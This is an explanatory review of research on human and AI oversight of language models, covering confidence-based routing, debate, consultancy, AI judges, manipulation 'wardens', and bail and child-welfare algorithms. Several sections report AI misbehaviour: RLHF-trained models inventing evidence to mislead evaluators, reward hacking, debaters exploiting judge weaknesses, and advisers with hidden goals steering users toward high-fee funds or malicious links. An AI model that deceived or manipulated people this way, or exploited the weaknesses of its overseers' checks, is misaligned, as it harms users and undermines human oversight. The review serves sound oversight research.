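A third wave of experiments suggests that this explains much of the difference. It drew on the same pool of raters but this time included an unaided group alongside the assisted ones. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% earlier. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time. Quotations made no detectable difference to accuracy, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%. Routing reached 90.3% accuracy with unaided raters, 90.5% with quotations and 88.9% with the fullest display.

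Routing therefore held up better than assistance. Jain and colleagues conclude that the right kind of help changes as raters improve. Some of the apparent improvement could come from better raters being more willing to return. Returning raters might also have used the assistant in earlier experiments, so although they judged each sentence unaided, they may have learned from the assistant how to check sentences. An overseer who wants unaided verdicts from people the AI has never influenced would need new raters.

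The team has since left Google DeepMind to found a nonprofit, Sampura Research, with an initial $11 million grant from Coefficient Giving. In their announcement, *Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment*, the founders write that most research on scalable oversight uses language models in place of human judges, partly because this is cheaper and faster. Experiments with hundreds of human raters are therefore rare.

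### A follow-up on harder and more varied tasks

Routing might suit single-sentence fact-checking unusually well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on 1,886 items from nine sources, including long stories, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and conversations in which an AI may be deceiving someone. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and 420 people gave the baseline answers. They could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on those tools exclusively, so some of the "unaided" answers may have had AI help.

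On the 952 items in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of the human raters was right 49.9% of the time. Routing raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of about four items over the AI alone, which could easily be chance.

The gain was small because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items those were. On conversations that might involve deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. An overseer would most want a warning there, but a method that calls in people only when the AI reports low confidence would not provide one. People also lacked the advantage over the AI that had made routing work for DeepMind. On a test set of 122 items where the AI's confidence was especially low, individuals were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%.

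In one set of conversations, an AI tutor might be secretly pursuing its own goal. People caught attempts at social manipulation that the AI reviewing them missed, such as a tutor steering the conversation towards someone's email address, while the AI caught technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links. Sorting cases by type might therefore work better than sorting them by confidence, though Xu and colleagues found this pattern by reading a small number of items after the fact.

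They also tested two forms of help on the 122 low-confidence items. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Overall accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on items where the AI's own answer was right, and from 19.3% to 24.6% where that answer was wrong, though the latter increase could be chance.

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, because people adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. It would not count as over-reliance under the DeepMind definition, because people did no worse than the unaided group on the items the AI got wrong. A second candidate answer may have protected them, because it was sometimes right when the AI's preferred answer was not. But this protection is not reliable. Raters in the study by Shi and colleagues saw up to three candidates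 and still did much worse than unaided raters on the questions the AI got wrong.

Suggestions seemed to help most when they made an answer easy to check, for instance by giving the reader of a long story something specific to look for. They did harm on tedious problems, where people accepted the suggestion instead of working through the steps. People also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right.

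In the other form of help, the AI split each question into smaller ones, answered them, and asked a person for input where its confidence was below 80%. It then combined the answers into a final one. This raised accuracy from 45% to 55% on questions that require several separate facts, but all 17 deception items came out wrong, including nine that a majority of unaided raters had got right. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get someone to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The assisting AI split the case into ten questions about topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

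With this method, the final verdict is mostly the AI's. On the long stories, the AI referred only 0.5% of its smaller questions to people, and the combined answers were exactly as accurate as the AI's own. An overseer who compared these combined answers with unaided human ones would mostly be comparing an AI with a person.

### Why group averages do not reveal changed verdicts

All the comparisons between assisted and unaided raters in these experiments are between different people, so the number of changed verdicts is unknown.

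On the sentences the AI got wrong, DeepMind's unaided raters were right 61.5% of the time and those with quotations 64.0%. Per 100 ratings, the quotations could have corrected 2.5 wrong ones and spoiled none, or corrected 38.5 and turned 36 right ones wrong. The second case is implausible, but it fits the averages equally well. The finding that quotations did no harm means only that harmful changes did not outnumber helpful ones. With reasoning and verdicts added, harmful changes must have outnumbered helpful ones by about 16 per 100 ratings, but there could have been anywhere from 16 to 55 harmful changes.

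Xu and colleagues compared the majority votes of assisted and unaided raters item by item. On 24 of 191 low-confidence items, the unaided majority was wrong and the assisted majority adopted a correct answer from the AI's two suggestions. On another 15, the unaided majority was right, but the assisted majority was wrong and neither suggestion was correct. But each majority came from only a few people, and different people gave the assisted and unaided answers, so some of these differences would probably have appeared without assistance.

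### Reading a difference after evidence and after a verdict

An overseer can still use the DeepMind averages to estimate how likely the AI is to be right when a rater agrees or disagrees with it. The AI was right on 60.5% of the low-confidence sentences, and combining that figure with the raters' accuracy gives approximate probabilities for a single rating.

| What the rater saw | Chance the AI is wrong if the rater disagrees | Chance the AI is right if the rater agrees |
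|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 58% | 74% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 67% | 77% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 68% | 70% |

On these sentences, quotations alone gave the overseer a better signal than the fuller display, because they left raters better informed without telling them what to conclude. Raters who saw only the quotations disagreed with 64% of the AI's errors, compared with about 45% for raters who saw the fuller display. Disagreement from someone who has read the AI's whole case is still worth taking seriously, but agreement after the fuller display is weaker evidence that the AI is right than agreement from someone who saw neither.

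The same reasoning applies to a single changed verdict. Suppose the rater who marked the strawberry sentence false then saw only the AI's verdict, "Accurate", and changed their own to true. That word contains no information about strawberries, so the rater either deferred to the AI or took the disagreement as a reason to check again. If the rater didn't check again, the new verdict only repeats the AI's.

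If the rater had instead seen only the quotations, they would have had no verdict to copy. A change to "true" would probably come from comparing the figures, so the overseer could give it more weight as a separate opinion. It would still not be fully independent, because the AI chose the quotations, and a rater may guess the AI's view when the quotations all support the same answer.

This matters more if the AI might be misaligned. DeepMind trained its assistant to choose relevant quotations, and the assistant's mistakes were unintentional. The experiments do not show how well raters would perform with an assistant that picked real quotations to mislead them. An assistant can also leave out important points unintentionally. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could recognise flaws in answers that they could not explain in a critique, so the lack of a critique does not show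 that a passage is sound.

A critic that only looks for flaws will tend to lower ratings, so a lower rating after a critique is weak evidence that the answer is bad until someone has checked the flaw. An overseer could measure how far ratings fall when the critic comments on answers already known to be good, and attribute a drop of that size to the criticism itself. When comments are pasted into a review form, a reviewer may leave one unchanged without having read it.

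When a rater sees evidence, reasoning and a verdict all at once, an overseer cannot tell which of them changed the rater's mind. The overseer could separate the effect of the evidence from the rest by recording the rater's verdict before any help, again after the quotations, and again after the AI's reasoning and verdict. If the rater still answered "false" after reading the quotations and switched only at the last step, the evidence alone was not enough to persuade them. None of these experiments measured the same rater repeatedly in this way, although some studies of debate between AIs do record a judge's belief before and after the arguments.

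## Experiments that record a judge's view before and after hearing from an AI

Some researchers ask people for an answer, let them hear from an AI, and then ask again, so they can count helpful and harmful changes directly. The experiments on people have no group that answers twice without hearing from an AI, so some of the changes may come from reconsidering the question rather than from the AI.

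### Knowing the answer or judging the AI

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues had people answer hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model. Some questions tested factual knowledge, and others were about stories too long to read in full within the five-minute limit. People with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information had helped.

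Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and found that people who answered the factual questions correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who answered wrongly (5.6). Accuracy was highest among those who sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

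That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without any real oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives a score of 55%. A model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person copies the model on every question they don't know, the score rises to 76%, even though they haven't judged any of the model's answers. Once a better model knows everything the person knows, the pair scores the same as the model alone.

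The message counts are weak evidence for this account, because harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more errors. The account also can't explain the story questions, where nobody could know the answers in advance and the message counts had no clear relation to accuracy.

### Conversations with a model that is usually right

In their first experiment, described fully in the longer version of *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia and colleagues chose two-option questions that most people could only guess at, to remove the advantage of prior knowledge. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each of 192 people answered four questions, giving a probability for each answer before and after a conversation with an early version of GPT-3.5. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time. When asked directly,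 it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

People's accuracy rose from 55% before they talked to the model to 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%, so people would have done slightly better by copying its direct answers. The four-point gap was larger than chance would explain.

People moved toward the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. When it was right, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave that answer by about 4.5 on average, enough to take someone from 50% to 82%. When it was wrong, the odds grew by a factor of about 2.2, enough to take someone from 50% to 69%. The direction of the shift therefore didn't indicate whether the model was right, though its size gave some indication.

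The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions that people answered, and people ended up right on 72 of those, or 38%. If they had started near 50% on these questions, the conversations lowered their accuracy by about 12 points. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In another 40, about a fifth of the 192 questions the model got wrong, people had noticed the model contradicting itself or had pieced together the right answer by questioning it in different ways. The other 12 were mostly slips and lucky guesses.

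Even this success may not last. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that deceives competently or has consistent false beliefs.

Half of the participants also read two AI-written arguments before the conversation, one for each answer. Reading both made people more cautious, and the odds they gave the model's answer grew by a factor of about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for people who had not read the arguments. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. On the questions the model got wrong, those who had read the arguments were clearly more accurate, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

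It is hard to tell whether the arguments improved people's judgment or only made them trust the model less. The arguments reduced movement toward right and wrong answers by similar amounts, which suggests lower trust. But lower trust should also have made people somewhat less accurate where the model was right, and Recchia and colleagues found no such loss. DeepMind's raters, who read a similar pair of arguments about single sentences, did about as well as raters without help.

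### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

The participants in the first experiment had no outside source to check the model against. In the second, 106 British freelancers each worked through 48 questions on similar topics over several weeks. They gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, another after reading its answer and explanation, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and participants knew it was usually right. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

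Final accuracy was 73% for people with the list and 74% for people without it, close to GPT-4's 75%. Ten others who searched the web without seeing any AI answer averaged 73%, so from the averages alone, the AI's answer appears to have had no effect.

The spread of individual scores suggests otherwise. Scores in the group without the list had a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points. If people had answered each of the 48 questions independently with a 74% chance of being right, the standard deviation would have been about 6 points. This suggests that most people gave the same answers, presumably GPT-4's. The ten people who only searched had a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers.

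An overseer would learn more from the people who only searched, even though they were no more accurate on average. If their errors were independent of GPT-4's, an answer that one of them and GPT-4 agreed on would be right 89% of the time. If the person had copied GPT-4, the chance would stay at 75%. The errors were probably not fully independent, since some questions are hard for everyone. Ten people is also a very small sample.

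Research raised people's average confidence in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong, where average confidence should have fallen. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and 20 minutes of research would expose 30% of its wrong answers. A person who finds nothing against an answer can reasonably become more confident in it, going from 75% to 81%. But people who find a contradiction should abandon the answer, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall to 57%.

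Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. Participants seem to have become more confident in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. One reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI was correct. The effect persisted in a second wave of participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer.

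GPT-4's lists of suggested research questions did not help people find its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to review the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly. The experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

### Debate and consultancy

In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, on the theory that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge may question the AI. In the standard version, the experimenters assign the AI the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always defers is right half the time.

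Recchia's participants used a different arrangement, *open consultancy*, in which the AI argues for the answer it prefers. A judge who defers to the AI is then as accurate as the AI, so it is much harder for another oversight method to do better. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which people judging a leading model did better with another method than with open consultancy.

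Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared debate with standard consultancy in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Earlier experiments had found an advantage for debate mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Carro and colleagues used no hidden text. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded research and decided such flights were not viable.

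Each participant chose a statement, then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy over three rounds, and chose again. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
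| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |

The gain from debate is statistically significant (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests), while the small decline under consultancy could easily be chance. This does not prove that the two groups differ, and chance could also explain the gap between their final accuracies. The debate group started unusually low, at 41%, which left more wrong verdicts to correct, but this explains only part of its gain. If 23 people in the group had changed their verdicts at random, about 59% of the changes would have corrected a wrong verdict, compared with the 83% that did.

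The estimated benefit is smaller in a larger sample. Another 232 people read debates of the same kind and gave a second verdict before discussing the case with anyone. Across all 324 people, debate produced 58 helpful and 25 harmful changes, and accuracy rose from 48% to 59%.

The number of changed verdicts would have misled an overseer who saw nothing else. Consultancy changed 43% of verdicts and debate 25%. Confidence was just as misleading, rising from 57 to 73 out of 100 under consultancy and from 58 to 68 under debate. The useful difference was in the direction of the changes. Under consultancy, they split almost evenly between corrections and new errors, as they would if people deferred to an AI that argued for the wrong statement half the time.

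People's confidence after a debate was a better guide to whether they were right than how much their confidence had risen. Carro and colleagues found that people who had read a debate gave the right verdict about 61% of the time, and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75. In groups that then discussed the case, confidence rose by another five points while accuracy stayed at about 62%.

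Debate helped most when people started with a mistaken general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft never existed. In the group of 92, these people's accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, which was still below chance even though they had heard the true case argued well. Accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among people who started with a correct general belief. The statements were short factual claims that no outside expert had checked, so the result may not extend to judging a long contract or a piece of research.

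In standard debate, debaters must defend their assigned answers even if they come to think the other side is right. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead let two disagreeing AI advisers look for the exact point in dispute and change their answers. AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% after standard debate. The method assumes that both advisers reason honestly, so it lacks the protection against a dishonest adviser that debate is supposed to provide.

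### Medical questions and persuasive wording

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an AI's analysis of each question, and could then revise their answers. Across 939 answers, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

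Eight models produced the analyses. The table gives helpful and harmful changes as shares of all answers, and the remaining changes were from one wrong option to another. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Model's accuracy | Answers changed | Helpful | Harmful | Changed answers that ended right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 67% |
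| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 37.8% | 25.6% | 2.4% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 85.1% | 28.4% | 22.2% | 3.7% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 31.2% | 20.0% | 1.2% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 25.3% | 14.7% | 2.7% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 18.0% | 10.7% | 2.7% | 59% |
| Tülu 3 8B, later training stage | 50.6% | 19.0% | 10.1% | 3.2% | 53% |
| Tülu 3 8B, earlier training stage | 50.0% | 30.9% | 15.1% | 6.6% | 49% |

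Here too, the number of changed answers is a poor indicator of the quality of the advice. People changed 30% of their answers after reading analyses by a model that was right 93% of the time, and 31% after reading analyses by one that was right half the time. Each row is based on only about 120 answers, so small differences between rows could easily be due to chance.

People responded differently to right and wrong models. When the model's answer was right, they corrected 36.4% of their own wrong answers and changed 5.6% of their right answers to wrong ones. When it was wrong, they corrected 17.4% of their wrong answers and changed 10.3% of their right ones. Surprisingly, people gained slightly even from wrong models, making 32 helpful changes and, calculating from the rates, about 15 harmful ones. Useful facts in a wrong analysis may have helped, as with DeepMind's quotations, but some people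 may just have done better on a second look.

Cheng and colleagues blame many of the harmful changes on the AI's wording. In one case, a participant had correctly judged that a patient with earwax and normal hearing had no other health problem. The AI acknowledged that the patient heard well but added that the wax "may be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss", and the participant switched to a wrong answer. In 59% of the explanations the researchers classified, people deferred to the AI as a reliable or expert source.

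This is suggestive, but the experiment did not show people the same information in different words, so it cannot separate the effect of wording from the effect of content. Participants had also learned the correct answers before they explained why they switched, which may have affected their memory of their reasons.

### Advisers trained for approval

None of these advisers had been trained to persuade the experiment's judges. RLHF can unintentionally train a model to persuade its evaluators, because it rewards whatever people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on small models of the time in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave evaluators outputs from before and after RLHF, with three minutes to check an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to check a program.

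Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. Wen and colleagues then looked at cases where the model was wrong both before and after training. The rate at which evaluators accepted these errors rose after training, by 24 points for answers about passages and 18 points for programs. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue more consistently. Their faulty programs were more likely to pass the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

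The training method makes the programming result less surprising. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. They chose these tests because their evaluators also relied on simple tests, but the reward made it likely that the model would write programs that pass easy tests and fail hard ones. The experiment also compares outputs rather than two verdicts from one person, so it records no changed verdicts.

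It still bears on them, because training for approval can remove the signs that people use to reject bad advice. The most successful participants in Recchia's study noticed contradictions, and the wrong answers from Wen's trained models contained fewer of them. If overseers measure how often people resist wrong advice before such training, they cannot assume the rate will be the same afterwards.

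More recent experiments have tested whether training with debate avoids this problem, with mixed results. Carro and colleagues describe two from 2026, both with AI judges. In one, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced *reward hacking* (scoring well without doing the task properly) compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, Wells and colleagues found that debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

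### A second AI that warns of manipulation

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) studied an AI instructed to mislead. Each of 120 people discussed four decisions with an AI adviser, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal, for example to sell a high-fee fund. Half the participants also had a "warden", a second, weaker AI that read the conversation and privately warned them when it suspected manipulation.

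People made the choice that served the adviser's hidden goal 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. These figures come from different groups of people, and nobody gave a verdict before the conversation. Some people would presumably have made that choice without any adviser, so the 65.4% figure overstates how many the adviser persuaded. The 35-point difference between the groups is better evidence because it does not depend on what people would have chosen alone.

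The warden also made people more suspicious of honest advisers. When an honest adviser was helping them, people made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often with the warden than without it. In the hiring task, the warden often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the choice.

Whether the warnings are worth having depends on how common hidden goals are. If a bad decision is equally harmful whether or not the adviser has a hidden goal, a warden like this one does more good than harm only when more than about 20% of advisers have one. The real threshold is probably lower, because manipulated decisions may be more harmful and some of the 8.6 points came from reasonable caution, such as when people offered a coding assistant a few files instead of access to a whole folder. But if manipulation were much rarer, most of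 the verdicts the warden changed would be ones it should have left alone.

### AI judges and false cues

Debate helped AI judges less consistently than it helped people. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

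Differences in starting accuracy explain part of the contrast between Claude and people. Claude and the group of 92 people both gave up 10.5% of their right verdicts, but the people were right only 41% of the time beforehand and so had many errors to correct. A judge that started at 85% and changed right and wrong verdicts at the same rates as these people would lose about four points of accuracy, because its break-even ratio is much higher.

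AI judges have an advantage for research because they can judge a case again with no memory of the first verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) used this in *Grounded but Not Immune* to test judges that grade the work of AI agents and can run code or query a database to check it. Each judge graded a piece of work three times, and the majority grade became its verdict. It then graded the same work three more times with a note claiming that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

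After reading the note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 18% of its right verdicts to wrong ones and 30% of its wrong verdicts to right ones. At those rates, a judge that was 80% accurate would lose about eight percentage points of accuracy. The note contradicted every first verdict, as the dissenter did in Tang and Lin's audit, so it pointed to the right one whenever the judge had been wrong but could not help the judge decide which verdicts to change.

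The two Claude models that Brown and colleagues tested as judges changed more right verdicts to wrong ones in the cases they investigated longest. In about 70% of their right-to-wrong changes, they gathered the right evidence, stated the right conclusion, and then reversed it to match the note. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had transferred correctly but still failed the work. An overseer reading such a record would need to compare the verdict with the evidence, because the amount of checking would not reveal the error.

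When a one-line warning told Sonnet not to defer to earlier reviews, it abandoned 5% of its right verdicts instead of 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of its wrong ones instead of 30%. For a judge that was 80% accurate, the warning would reduce the loss in accuracy from about eight points to under two. It mostly made the judge change its verdicts less often, and only slightly improved its choice of which ones to change. About a third of the helpful changes had come from checks that the judge had skipped the first time, so ignoring every earlier review would lose some real corrections.

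In a related test, where Sonnet had to list the faults in an agent's work, telling Sonnet in a note that a fault was present influenced it far more than asking it to check for the fault. An overseer who wants a judge to look into an earlier reviewer's concern can pass it on as a question, without the reviewer's answer.

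## Evidence from hospitals, courts and public agencies

Judges, child-welfare workers and doctors already use algorithmic advice on real cases, where errors arise naturally and a wrong decision can harm someone. They rarely record a verdict before seeing the advice, so field studies can almost never show whether the advice changed it. Most of these studies count *overrides*, which are final decisions that go against advice the person has seen. An override usually means that the advice did not change the person's mind, so override rates are a poor measure of how many verdicts changed.

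### A randomised trial in bail hearings

When police arrest someone in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or to release the person on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial that selected at random the hearings in which the judge received an algorithm's recommendation. The algorithm uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a crime or commit a violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The published counts give these rates:

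| What the algorithm recommended | Judge required cash bail, recommendation hidden | Judge required cash bail, recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

Judges disagreed with the algorithm in 30.1% of cases when they could not see its recommendation and in 24.5% when they could. If seeing the recommendation never led a judge who would have agreed with the algorithm to disagree, it changed 5.6% of all decisions, or about a fifth of those on which judge and algorithm would otherwise have disagreed. In the mostly experimental datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people adopted the AI's answer in almost 30% of disagreements.

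The changes went in both directions, so the overall share of people who had to post bail stayed almost the same. An overseer who monitored only that share would have concluded that judges were ignoring the algorithm.

The recommendations did not make the judges' decisions more accurate, so harmful changes roughly offset any helpful ones. The algorithm alone did worse than the judges, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. A large language model deciding in the judges' place also did worse than they did. *Man and Machine*, a 2026 review, similarly concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

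The trial randomised hearings rather than judges, so the same judge could see the algorithm's recommendations in some hearings and not in others. A judge who has read many recommendations may learn what the algorithm treats as risky and use that knowledge in hearings without a recommendation. The "unaided" decisions may therefore reflect the algorithm's influence, which would make the measured effect of the recommendations too small.

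### Selective labels

To score a bail decision, researchers need to know how the person would behave if released without bail, but they can observe this only for people the judge released that way. This is the *selective labels problem*, in which the decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe.

Researchers can check some overrides but not others. Judges who saw the algorithm's recommendation overrode it 232 times. In 162 of these cases they released someone for whom the algorithm had recommended bail, and the person's later behaviour could show that this was a mistake. In the other 70 they required bail from someone the algorithm would have released, and no later event can show that the bail was unnecessary. An overseer who scored only the first kind would find only lenient mistakes and might wrongly tell judges to be stricter. Similarly, when a developer rejects an AI agent's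 plan, nobody finds out whether the plan would have been safe.

Randomisation solves part of the problem. Suppose unaided judges release 75 of 100 people, of whom 15 get into trouble and 60 do not. Judges with a risk score release 75 of another 100, of whom 12 get into trouble and 63 do not. Nobody knows how many people in either group would have behaved well if released, but random assignment makes the number about the same in both. If it is 80, the unaided judges wrongly required bail from 20 people and the assisted judges from 17. If it is 75, the figures are 15 and 12. Either way, the assisted judges wrongly required bail from three fewer people and wrongly released three fewer. Ben-Michael and colleagues use this reasoning to compare the two ways of deciding without knowing the error rate of either, but it cannot show whether any particular override was right.

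People can also miss outcomes that are not hidden. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. The review cites an evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made the pattern hard to notice.

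### Judges who override a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. All the judges saw an algorithm's recommendation, so the study has no unaided comparison. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall.

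The researchers dealt with selective labels by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone, so their cases give a good idea of what would happen if every defendant were released. By plotting each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people released, and extending the line to a release rate of 100%, the researchers estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would miss court or face a new arrest if released. They repeated this for defendants below various risk scores, which let them compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate and avoid mistaking leniency for a lack of skill.

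On this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The algorithm was also a weak benchmark, since releasing only the people it recommended for release would have reduced misconduct from 14.7% to just 13.8%.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than random selection, but this result is less certain. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If releasing everyone would have produced a rate of 14.7%, the rate among detained defendants would have been only about 9%. Judges may have detained the safer people, but the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. At 15.7%, the rate for detained defendants would be about 15%, close to the rate for those released. The comparison with the algorithm needs less extrapolation,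 because judges released 88% of the defendants it rated safe.

The size of the successful minority is also uncertain. Ten percent of 62 judges is about six people, and with a standard error of six percentage points, the true share could be anywhere from close to zero to about 20%. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the successful ones.

The two groups of judges used information differently, which is better evidence that some judges have real skill. Both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an overseer could not have told them apart by counting overrides. But the more successful judges did better than a statistical model that predicted their decisions from the algorithm's inputs, which suggests that they used helpful information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental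 health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

Angelova and colleagues found that the algorithm beat most judges in the city they studied, while in Dane County the algorithm did worse than the judges. These findings seem to conflict, but the places, algorithms and measures all differ. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and judges required it in about 25%. If most people would behave well when released, a stricter rule makes more mistakes overall, even if it ranks people by risk better than the judges do. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by holding the release rate fixed. A disagreement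 between a human and an AI may likewise reflect different thresholds for acting, even when their assessments of the case are similar.

### Advice as cover for a decision

Advice can also change a decision by changing the consequences of a mistake for the person who makes it. Kentucky courts already had an algorithm's risk predictions when they began giving judges explicit bail recommendations. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that decisions changed even where the predictions had not. Albright, the economist who studied the change, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation gets less of the blame if the released person commits a crime.

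The judges in that account learned nothing new about the defendant, and they did not need to believe that the algorithm's judgment was better than their own. Raters might change their verdicts for a similar reason if their employer scores them on agreement with an AI.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, reports that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual rate shortly afterwards, and misconduct barely changed.

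### Child-welfare screeners and a software fault

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 an algorithm has used government records to give most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. When the part of the score that predicts removal from the home is 18 or more, a worker who decides not to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

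The county later discovered that a fault had been entering zeros for some records, so workers had seen wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones shown. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

This accident partly avoids the selective labels problem, because the researchers could tell that a score was wrong without knowing what happened to the child. But they could tell only that it differed from the score the algorithm should have displayed, and that corrected score is still a prediction. A worker whose override agreed with the corrected score may still have made the wrong decision for the family.

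Workers who ignored the score altogether would produce the same pattern. They had the call itself and could look up the underlying records, so their decisions would tend to follow the true risk whatever the score was. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screening decisions changed markedly after the county introduced the tool, which suggests that workers did not ignore it completely. But according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), screeners received very little information about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable and made a collaborative game of trying to understand it.

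Most of the faulty scores were also close to the correct ones, and the errors came from records that the scoring left out but a worker could see. The study is therefore good evidence that people can catch an error when they have the missing information. A harder test would be whether they can catch an AI misreading a document that nobody else has read.

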